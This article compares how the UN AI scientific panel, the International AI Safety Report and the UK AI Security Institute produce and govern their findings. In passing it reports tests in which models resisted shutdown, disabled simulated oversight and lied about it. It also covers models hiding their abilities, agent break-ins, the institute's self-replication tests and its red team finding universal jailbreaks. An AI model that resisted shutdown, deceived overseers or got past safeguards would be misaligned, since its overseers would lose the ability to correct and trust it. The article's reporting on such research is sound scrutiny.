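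Other members also work with or for governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. A rule against state ties would exclude them too. It matters more whether someone can safely contradict their government, and a manager at a Russian state bank is probably less free to do that than a scientist in Australia or Japan.

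All 40 members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. They did so as UN "experts on mission", a legal status with its own rules of conduct, according to the United Nations. The promise gives members a reason to refuse requests from officials, but it does less to stop them from avoiding a subject because they can guess how their government would react.

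### The UN as host, and the donors

The panel also needs protection from the UN itself. Oweke describes UN agencies that compete for responsibility over digital policy because donor funding has shrunk. Some lobby governments to strengthen their mandates. Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the panel only administrative and logistical help, and did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat alone.

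The digital office now coordinates the secretariat, which also has staff from other agencies, including ITU and UNESCO. The same three bodies reviewed the candidates. Nine officials from across the UN system served as rapporteurs for the July 2026 report, including three from UNESCO and two from ITU.

Three people from United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm, helped draft and edit the report. They answered to the panel's members on content and language, while the university remained their employer for administrative purposes. This division is sensible because staff who write up experts' notes can change the emphasis without changing the facts. However, the published safeguard covers only these three people, not the nine rapporteurs.

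The report's launch showed why the separation matters. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, but Guterres used its findings to tell governments "do not wait". He then left the briefing before the co-chairs spoke, out of respect for the panel's independence. A secretary-general is entitled to draw political conclusions from a scientific report, but the digital office, which coordinates the panel's secretariat, works for him. Tucker and colleagues want a clear barrier between the secretariat and the scientific work because that office has its own policy mandate.

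The General Assembly provided no new budget for the panel. It asked the secretary-general to support the work "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from governments, companies, foundations and others, on condition that the UN makes them public. The July report lists four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group created by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam. The secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without these donors.

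Tucker and colleagues object that the UN published the donors' names without the amounts, the conditions or the split between money and in-kind help. They also find it awkward that a panel worried about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies depends on three rich governments and a fund with roots in technology wealth. They suggest pooling contributions so that nobody could connect one government's money with a particular report.

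A common pool would help only if enough donors joined it, and many of the foundations interested in AI got their money from the technology industry. Tech Policy Press, which published this critique, disclosed that it had also received grants from the Omidyar Network.

In April 2025 the UK government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, to support the International AI Safety Report. Kahl notes that there was no competition, and that the government's first reason was Mila's "unique relationship" with the report's chair. The UN panel's report, by contrast, does not include the amounts its donors gave.

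### Who checks the declarations?

UN panel members must declare their interests and keep their declarations up to date. According to Kahl, the UN assessed these declarations before it nominated anyone and agreed on precautions where necessary, including recusal (staying out of work that poses a conflict of interest). Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the July report, so readers could not tell which members had agreed to stay out of which work.

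Tucker and colleagues describe how three scientific bodies handle experts' conflicts of interest. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of experts' disclosure forms, the World Health Organization has experts disclose their interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues recommend the most open of these models for the UN panel, along with a conflict-of-interest committee that can enforce recusal.

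The need for published declarations of interest became clearer in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding, but without declarations the panel cannot easily show which members had such ties and which passages they worked on.

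The panel's July report contains ordinary examples of these conflicts. It cites research by several members, including Sonia Livingstone on children and Bilal Mateen on AI in clinics. It also cites an article on the accuracy of a health assistant that uses GigaChat, a model from Sberbank's technology group. None of this is improper, since the UN wanted experts who had done important research. A published rule that members do not judge their own studies or their employers' products would remove most of the suspicion and take almost no effort.

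### Bengio's several roles

Bengio's position raises separate questions about money and opinions. Besides working on the two international assessments, he is, according to Kahl, a member of the EU's scientific panel and chair of the group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He also sits on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by AISI. That fund awarded LawZero up to £697,756 over 21 months for a project that Bengio leads. LawZero is a non-profit that he founded to develop safer kinds of AI.

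The UK government told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects receive grants, and that the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio personally. Its answer did not cover what interests the board members had declared or whether any had recused themselves. Kahl alleges no wrongdoing, but he argues that each institution can follow its own rules while nobody checks how one person's roles affect each other. He wants every institution to consider a candidate's other posts that bear on the job it is offering.

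Bengio's opinions would raise a question about his independence even if LawZero had never received public money. He has argued for years that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and needs stronger safeguards. When the UN panel's report came out, he said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause such harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Someone who holds this view may unintentionally scrutinize a reassuring study more closely than an alarming one. Findings that current training methods are dangerous also strengthen the case for LawZero's research.

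Tucker and colleagues think that the report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much relative to the harms of existing systems, and that these priorities resemble the research interests of the panel's most prominent members. They object that readers cannot tell whether the report emphasizes a subject because it matters most or because of who was on the panel, though they do not doubt those members' integrity.

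The evidence for this is mixed. Security takes up only a small part of the report's findings, while human rights, culture and children have their own sections. But the panel's first thematic brief, in September 2026, was about AI agents and the loss of human control, a subject close to Bengio's concerns. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* reports that the brief examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A panel with a different co-chair might well have chosen the same subject that summer.

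In public, Bengio also keeps his role as the panel's co-chair separate from his advocacy. At the launch of the July report, a journalist asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations were not the panel's role and would make its work "very politicized", according to the United Nations transcript. In October he signed the scientists' letter calling for an international body to set containment standards. He respected the panel's limits, but a government that opposes such a body will notice that the panel's co-chair signed the letter.

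Excluding scientists with strong public views would not solve the problem, because it would remove many of the people who know the subject best and favour those who keep their opinions private. The IPCC also relies on a mixture of authors instead of excluding people for their opinions. Bengio's views are well known, so readers can take them into account.

Shared authorship provides more protection at the UN than in the safety report. Bengio did not choose the UN panel's members, who elected him and Ressa themselves. Ressa said that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim". The safety report's chair selects its writers, so the protection there depends more on whether he invites people who disagree with him.

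The safety report handles dissent better than the UN panel does. It records disagreement, as it did with Ireland's objection, while the panel's members say only that they broadly agree and that nobody has to endorse every point. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal for the panel included notes of dissenting opinions. If the panel adopted them, a minister could see whether nearly all 40 members supported the panel's warning about losing control of AI or were divided over it, and would have less reason to wonder how much of the warning came from the co-chair.

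## How the two international reports are written and agreed

Neither the International AI Safety Report 2026 nor the UN Scientific Panel's July 2026 report needed government approval of its text. The safety report's writers spent months on drafts and outside review, and the rules the UK drew up for the project are public. The UN panel's members had about three months, and they have said very little publicly about how they chose their evidence or settled their disagreements.

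### Writing the International AI Safety Report

More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Bengio led them, with two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads. Planning began in February 2025. The writers considered evidence published before December 2025, about two months before the report came out.

Outside specialists first read early drafts in their own fields. The writers then combined the chapters and sent the whole draft to the government nominees on the advisory panel, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society.

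Eighteen companies took part in the review, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They know their own systems and can catch technical mistakes, but they have an interest in softer wording. The writers accepted comments "where appropriate". The IPCC publishes review comments and the writers' answers, but the rules for this review do not require that, so a reader cannot check whether OpenAI, for example, asked for changes to a passage about its own models.

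Thirty civil society organisations also commented. At least five of them, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, employ people who helped write the report, so part of this review came from the writers' colleagues.

Governments had a limited role. Bengio and colleagues explain that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the advisory panel. The nominees gave "technical feedback only" and had no vote.

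In February 2024, the UK government published the procedure for handling objections from the nominees on the advisory panel. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice while the writers are working, and the secretariat collects its comments. Bengio and the secretariat try to get the nominees to agree. If they fail, Bengio decides. Nominees who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

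The same rules give Bengio the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a more collective arrangement, in which the writers "jointly had full discretion" under his leadership and he kept "ultimate responsibility". The two descriptions could conflict if Bengio and a chapter lead disagreed about a sentence.

It is also unclear whether the 2024 rules still apply. They formally covered only the first report and called for a review and update before any later one. The UK government last changed its page about them in July 2025, when it revised the list of nominees but recorded no new rules.

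The 2024 rules allow writers to use studies that have not been peer reviewed, because peer review is too slow for such a fast-moving field. The rules call for "high-quality sources" but do not define quality. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside many references to work by AI companies, such as OpenAI's account of GPT-5, so that readers can judge for themselves. They also end their discussion of each risk with the main gaps in the evidence. Unlike the IPCC, they do not rate their findings on fixed scales.

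The reports generally present disagreement as a dispute among researchers and cite sources for each side. On jobs, for instance, they say that some economists predict modest effects while others think AI could greatly reduce wages and employment. They attribute much of this dispute to whether economists assume that AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. That explanation is useful to a minister because it suggests what to watch for, but it does not show how many of the reports' own contributors hold each view.

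### Three months of work at the UN

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held a three-day in-person plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings, or more than three a week, between its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and the launch of its report on 1 July. Most members had other jobs. Oweke points out in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that most were also unfamiliar with UN politics and procedure.

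The safety report's writers consulted outsiders before they published. The UN panel seems to have published first and left most of its outside consultation for later. Its members describe the July report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and their account of the process mentions no outside review of the draft.

The report contains some small mistakes that reviewers might have caught. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new "compared to 1945", but the figure in the economy chapter is for the United States alone, where roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. Elsewhere, the members write that AI tools have produced gains in education when teachers were well prepared, but the study they cite is a 2017 evaluation of a programme that gave laptops to children.

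Neither mistake affects the report's main conclusions. But the IPCC's false date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers was also one detail in a very long report, and it did a lot of damage.

The members agreed on the text by "broad consensus", and nobody has to endorse every point. They describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning that it was not unanimous. Some such standard is unavoidable because the members have different expertise. A specialist in children's rights, for example, cannot vouch for a passage on software vulnerabilities.

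The members have not said how much support a finding needed to stay in the report, or whether they ever voted. "Broad" could therefore mean that 38 members supported every finding, or that a different group of 15 objected to each one.

The panel's members do report some disagreements among other researchers. One estimate of AI's contribution to productivity is under 1% over ten years, while in another scenario output rises roughly tenfold as wages fall sharply. The members also list seven areas in which they cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including labour markets, the environment and the effectiveness of governance. This shows readers where the research is weak, but not where the members disagreed with each other.

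The panel's members also cite the International AI Safety Report, including on the evidence dilemma and the lack of independent testing. Two more people connected with the panel are among the safety report's named authors: Balaraman Ravindran, a panel member, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat. This overlap is another reason not to treat the two reports as separate opinions.

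### Has the UN panel published its rules?

The UN General Assembly (2025) resolution that founded the panel specifies what it must produce and how long members serve, but not how they should reach conclusions. At the panel's first meeting, António Guterres told the members that they would establish their working methods within a few months, according to *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Oweke explains that the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write the rules and administer them.

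The United Nations record shows that in February the UK asked the members to agree on procedures and publish them. They have probably agreed on some, since 40 people could hardly have finished a report without any.

There is no sign that the United Nations panel has published rules of procedure. In the July report, the members say how many times they met and state their standard of agreement, but they do not explain how they selected studies or what happened when someone objected. The United Nations FAQ page mentions working groups, disclosure of interests and informal consultation with outsiders, but no rules of procedure. The main menu of the panel's website does not list a page for them either.

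Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish how it assesses evidence, chooses priorities and treats minority positions, and how much agreement counts as consensus. They also ask for meeting summaries, records of deliberation and responses to expert feedback. The panel could easily publish its methods. Full records of discussions could do harm, because a member who works for a technology company or a state bank might speak less freely if their employer could read every remark. Summaries without names would avoid most of this problem.

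The European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025) requires the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act to adopt rules of procedure by simple majority and to review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting, including the "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline.

The General Assembly could have made a similar demand without letting governments write the rules. The EU's experts adopt their rules on a proposal from their secretariat and with its agreement. That part of the EU model would have suited the UN badly, though, because it would have given the digital office a say in matters that governments wanted to leave to the experts.

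The rules will matter more as people come to rely on the panel. In November 2026, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* suggested using the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for the governments' meeting in May 2027. If the panel published its methods before then, governments could judge whether to trust the next report.

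### One finding in both reports

The UN panel's executive summary contains an alarming sentence: "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." A minister who read only the summary might well remember that sentence.

The support for this sentence is spread over three parts of the report. In the section on AI agents, the panel's members write that current oversight cannot adequately manage the risk of losing control, partly because it does not reliably detect a model that hides its abilities or intentions. They cite no source for this. In the section on security, they call the problem of keeping agents controllable as their abilities grow "unsolved". The section on governance comes closest to the summary's wording, but there they write that the methods "remain underdeveloped".

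"Lacking" and "underdeveloped" mean different things. If reliable methods do not exist, a government might keep autonomous systems out of power grids altogether. If methods exist but need more work, it might pay for research and allow limited trials.

The governance section's only source for the claim is *Corrigibility*, a 2015 theoretical paper by Nate Soares and colleagues on how to design an AI system that would let people correct it or shut it down. The paper reasonably supports the point that researchers have long found this problem difficult. But it appeared years before today's AI agents, so it cannot show that the methods available in 2026 are inadequate.

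Bengio and colleagues spend about eight pages on loss of control and cite more than 60 sources. They define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gave them the opportunity.

Their closest statement to the UN panel's is that alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, "remains an open scientific problem". They call the field of "AI control", which tries to manage systems that may be misaligned, "nascent". They describe several methods under development, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and using some AI systems to oversee others, but think it is unclear whether current alignment research will be enough as AI becomes more capable.

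The two reports also present experiments differently. The UN panel's summary mentions laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Bengio and colleagues describe similar behaviour, in which models disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it, but they add that researchers had told the models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The result is still worrying, because people do give careless instructions, but it is weaker evidence that a model would resist control without such an instruction.

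| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Alignment is an "open scientific problem"; AI control is "nascent" | Reliable methods are "lacking" in the summary and "underdeveloped" in the governance section |
| Evidence | More than 60 sources on loss of control, including recent experiments | One theoretical paper from 2015 for the closest statement in the body; other sources for related risks |
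| Certainty | Current systems cannot cause loss of control; the evidence is too weak to say whether later ones will | A flat statement with no level of confidence |
| Disagreement | Experts differ greatly on how likely loss of control is | None reported on this point |

Some of the difference may come from the dates. The UN panel could consider several months of newer evidence, including the tests in April 2026 in which an unreleased Anthropic model found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents, which became public after the panel had finished, also fit its blunter wording. They showed that developers' containment methods were unreliable, although they were not loss of control in Bengio and colleagues' strict sense, because people could still stop the agents.

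The UN panel's sentence is therefore probably right, but the panel did not show why. It also left loss of control off its list of subjects on which it could not draw confident conclusions, although experts disagree about loss of control more than about most of the subjects listed.

### What IPCC-style approval would have required

Under the IPCC's procedures, the authors would have had to rate the evidence and agreement behind this finding, and would probably have needed to split it in two. They might have rated the claim that no current method reliably controls highly autonomous AI as "medium evidence, high agreement", and the claim that this could lead to a catastrophe as only "limited evidence, low agreement", with no level of confidence.

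Experts and governments would next have commented on drafts, and the authors would have answered each comment in writing. Someone would surely have questioned the use of a 2015 paper to support a claim about AI in 2026. But three months would probably have been too short for three rounds of comments.

Finally, governments would have gone through the summary line by line. Delegates might have asked how reliable a method must be to count as "reliable", and the authors would have had to choose between "lacking" and "underdeveloped". These questions are useful, but a single government could also have blocked the sentence until the others agreed to weaken or delete it. The United States, where many of the leading developers are based, had voted against the panel's appointment and might have been tempted to do so.

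The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed an advisory council that would have been a compromise. Its 40 member states would have considered the work of a committee of 15 to 20 experts and four specialist groups. Because a two-thirds majority would have been enough, no single country could have removed the sentence.

The panel could have improved the evidence without relying on governments. It could have rated its findings, traced each sentence in the summary to its sources and answered reviewers in writing while keeping full control of the text.

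### Does the UN panel's definition of AI hide the people who make it?

The writer Eryk Salvaggio thinks the UN panel's report goes wrong at the start, with its definition of AI. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026) compares that definition with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD described AI as systems that pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act restored "designed to operate" in 2024. The UN panel's definition has neither phrase, and describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and "learn from experience".

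Salvaggio objects that this language makes AI sound like a person and leaves out the people who choose its data, its purpose and its degree of autonomy. Policymakers who adopt it may ask what AI will do next when they should ask who built it that way. He links the wording to Bengio's concern about systems that act in ways their designers did not expect, and argues that such warnings also help the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

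He acknowledges that the panel's members elsewhere blame harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions", but thinks much of the report undermines this. The report contains more statements like it than he suggests. The members also describe AI's power to persuade as "engineered, not inevitable", and write that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms" and that teaching people about AI is no substitute for developer responsibility.

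There is also good reason to avoid the phrase "human-defined objectives", because a definition limited to goals that people set would fit some AI failures badly. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. People had designed the agent and its training, but nobody had chosen that goal.

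That reply does not justify dropping "designed to operate". Developers decide how much autonomy to give a system even when they cannot predict everything it will do, so the panel could have kept those words without losing accuracy. Salvaggio is right that the omission matters, though probably less than he suggests, because a law can define AI without mentioning people and still place duties on the companies that supply it.

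His explanation of the wording is less convincing. The OECD had removed the same phrases almost three years earlier, before the UN panel existed, and computer scientists have long described machine learning as learning from experience. Without a record of the panel's discussions, outsiders cannot tell whether Bengio had anything to do with the definition.

### Criticism of the evidence

Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN panel dwells on the weaknesses of governance and says too little about laws that already work, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They fear that governments that believe existing law is useless will turn to arbitrary measures. They cite a US export-control order of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days before officials reversed it.

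The panel's members write that most of the necessary instruments "already exist" and that the open question is how to apply them. They also cite an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as a practical guide to protecting human rights. But they do not examine any AI law in enough detail for a government to decide whether to copy it. They say that evidence on how well these instruments work is thin, and several of the laws are very new.

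The critics have a better case when they object to the panel's use of evidence from developers. The report's long account of the Anthropic model that found software flaws relies heavily on Anthropic's publications and on Mozilla, which used the model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. The panel had few alternatives, because Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to the model. But the panel could have marked company sources, as the safety report does, to show readers which claims depended on a developer's word.

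## The UK AI Security Institute as an assessor inside government

Unlike the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, AISI tests models itself. Its staff write their own tests and run them on models from the leading companies. But AISI is part of the government it advises.

### From a taskforce to an institute

AISI began as a taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023. Ministers wanted to repeat the success of the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought COVID-19 vaccines quickly under a venture capitalist instead of a career official. That June they appointed another outsider, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, to chair the AI taskforce.

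Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023. By May 2026 investors expected it to be worth $900 billion, so avoiding this conflict of interest cost him a great deal.

The institute originated in a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Sunak that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The companies that AISI tests therefore helped convince the government that it needed such a body.

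Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The institute kept Hogarth as its chair and describes itself as a kind of start-up inside government. It recruits from technology companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Staff below the most senior level can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for a civil servant but low for a leading AI researcher. Many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars, and some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay.

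### The new name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the new name reflects a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

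The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the technology industry, saw the defence partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of frontier AI. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that these systems have weaknesses that could themselves endanger national security.

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and it largely did not. AISI still studies how chatbots affect people's political views and emotions, for example, although neither is clearly a security subject. But the episode showed that a minister could redefine AISI's remit in a speech. The UN panel's mandate, by contrast, can change only if the General Assembly agrees.

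### The move to the centre of government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and immediately abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which AISI had belonged. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, confirms that responsibility for AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* specifies the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which contains the parts of the Cabinet Office that directly serve the prime minister and cabinet.

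Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant, leads the new office (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, oversees AISI and attends cabinet. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors, and Hogarth remains its chair.

AISI is a directorate, or division, of a government department and has no separate legal existence. No act of Parliament sets out its duties or protects it from closure. In December 2026 its website still described it as part of the department that Burnham had abolished.

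Mint's September 2026 column *AI oversight* put the institute's technical staff at more than 100 and its annual budget at about £66 million. The institute received £240 million from the government in 2025, enough for between three and four years at that rate. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year.

The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, but Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports Hogarth's warning that reorganisations make civil servants leave. That is a particular danger for a small institute whose staff could earn far more elsewhere. AISI's leadership has already changed considerably. It had an interim director in May 2026, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time post at the end of September. She did so for personal reasons, and nothing suggests that the move was the cause.

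### How AISI tests a model

An evaluation starts by identifying a serious harm and what a person or an AI system would need to be able to do to cause it. AISI studies, for example, the risk of an AI system copying itself across the internet without permission. The system would have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), obtain computing power, install a copy of itself and keep that copy running.

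AISI then turns these abilities into tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations that covers all four stages of self-replication. In one task a model has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy time on a cloud company's computers.

Testers score attempts at many cybersecurity tasks by hiding a short piece of text, called a flag, in a computer network with deliberate weaknesses. A model that produces the flag has evidently broken into the network, so a program can mark the attempt automatically.

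Laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, are harder to grade. Other language models score them from 1 to 10, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. Scientists have carried out some of the protocols in a laboratory to check the grades, but AISI says that confirming that automated graders are reliable remains a major task.

When the tasks are ready, testers connect the model to a "scaffold", software that lets it use tools such as a command line or a search engine and work through many steps. They usually run each task ten times, because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A model that succeeds three times out of ten scores 0.3 for that task, and AISI averages these scores across all tasks.

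The quality of the scaffold can change the result a lot. AISI's staff once spent two weeks improving the scaffold for a leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A low score may therefore mean only that the testers did not prepare the model well. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do, partly because it often cannot give them extra training for a task. In safety testing, underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, since a criminal may have months to work on a scaffold.

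Testers can run all this on Inspect, a free software platform that AISI released in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts each task to the model and controls its tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. A tester can therefore swap in a new model or a better scaffold and keep everything else the same. Inspect also logs every step, which helps testers tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool broke.

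Companies, universities and other governments can use Inspect for their own tests, which lets them examine AISI's basic method. But AISI keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests that matter most to national security.

To compare models with people, AISI gave its biology and chemistry questions to people with PhDs or similar experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports that models now beat the biology experts by up to 60%, which means that the best models score about 61%, since 61 is 60% more than 38. A reader could easily take the claim to mean a lead of 60 percentage points, which would put the best models at 98%.

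The comparison is weaker for cybersecurity because AISI measures the length of a task by experts' estimates of how long it would take a human expert, not by timing people doing the work.

Finally, AISI reports the results. It tells the developer about weaknesses so the company can fix them, and shares some findings only with companies and certain government agencies. The trends report combines results from many models without naming the models or their developers. This makes sense for a report on general progress, but a hospital choosing a chatbot cannot learn from it which company has the weakest safeguards.

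### What the tests have found

The trends report draws on two years of work with more than 30 frontier models. In most of its tests, AISI tracks the best result any model had achieved by a given date.

| Test | Early result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks for someone early in their career | Under 9% success in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
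| Simplified tasks from RepliBench | Under 5% for the best model of early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the experts' score in 2022 | Up to 60% above it |

To test whether a model would help someone do harm, AISI asked people without scientific training to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Some used frontier models and others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

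A ratio of odds can sound larger than the difference in success rates. If one in five people had succeeded with the internet alone, for instance, 4.7 times the odds would mean slightly more than half succeeded with a model. That would still be a large difference, and even the low end of the interval is well above one.

Writing a protocol is also easier than carrying it out. AISI reports that novices with access to a model have succeeded at difficult laboratory work, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second finding is hard to interpret, because determined or capable people may use a model more.

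AISI has also tested whether companies' safeguards stop models from giving dangerous answers. Its red team, a group of specialists who act as attackers, looks for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. The team has found one for every system it has tested.

The time needed to find a jailbreak is a better measure of progress. AISI measured how long a specialist took to get past the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new one. The comparison covered only two models, in one of the best-defended areas. Simple, widely available methods still worked on other recent models, and AISI found almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. The strength of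 safeguards seems to depend mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

Cybersecurity results have changed fastest. In the December 2025 report, AISI wrote that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. According to The New York Times, by May 2026 AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* quotes ministers' warning to companies that AISI had judged one of these models, Anthropic's Mythos, to be "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.

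AISI cautions that success in controlled tests on a simulated network may not carry over to a real one. Even so, the December report's account of these models' limits was out of date within about five months.

In 2026 AISI also compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. It found that recent open-weight models were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The shorter gap makes early testing more valuable, because when AISI finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, the government may have only half a year to prepare before criminals can download a model with the same ability.

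### Close to ministers

Although no AI company pays AISI's staff, the institute needs the companies' cooperation because it gets unreleased models only under voluntary agreements. A company that disliked AISI's findings could become less helpful. Some AISI staff may also hope to return to the industry.

A related problem arose at ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic but planned to stay on at ARIA. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan, which is included in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Hogarth set a much better precedent when he decided to sell his Anthropic shares.

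AISI has less protection from ministers, who want AI to bring investment and economic growth as well as to be safe. The government has had both aims since it founded the institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the 2023 founding document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, begins its introduction with the benefits of AI for growth, health and public services. In 2025 the department announced AISI's new name in the same press release as an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow.

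Since the 2026 move, AISI has shared an office with a new AI Taskforce led by Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. The new taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and promotes the use of AI in public services. It is not connected to the 2023 taskforce.

Until September 2026, Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) quotes Narayan praising her for building up the institute and for establishing "AI Growth Zones", areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser. Combining a senior job at AISI with an advisory one can help warnings reach the prime minister quickly. It has also made someone whose job is to find dangers in AI models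 partly responsible for attracting the companies that make them.

There is no public evidence that ministers have changed or suppressed an AISI finding. In November 2026 AISI warned Burnham in a letter that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted from it in Parliament.

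That counts in AISI's favour, but it was not a hard test of its independence. Burnham wants an international agreement on AI safety in 2027, when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies, and the letter supported his case. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed ministers, such as a serious fault in a model the government had just bought for the health service. Under the present arrangement, ministers could keep such a finding private.

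AISI is also taking on work beyond evaluation. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces that the institute will publish details of proposed international safety standards for the G20 to discuss. AISI's experience of testing should make the standards more realistic, but helping to write them will make it harder for the institute to report later that they do not work.

### Should AISI have legal powers?

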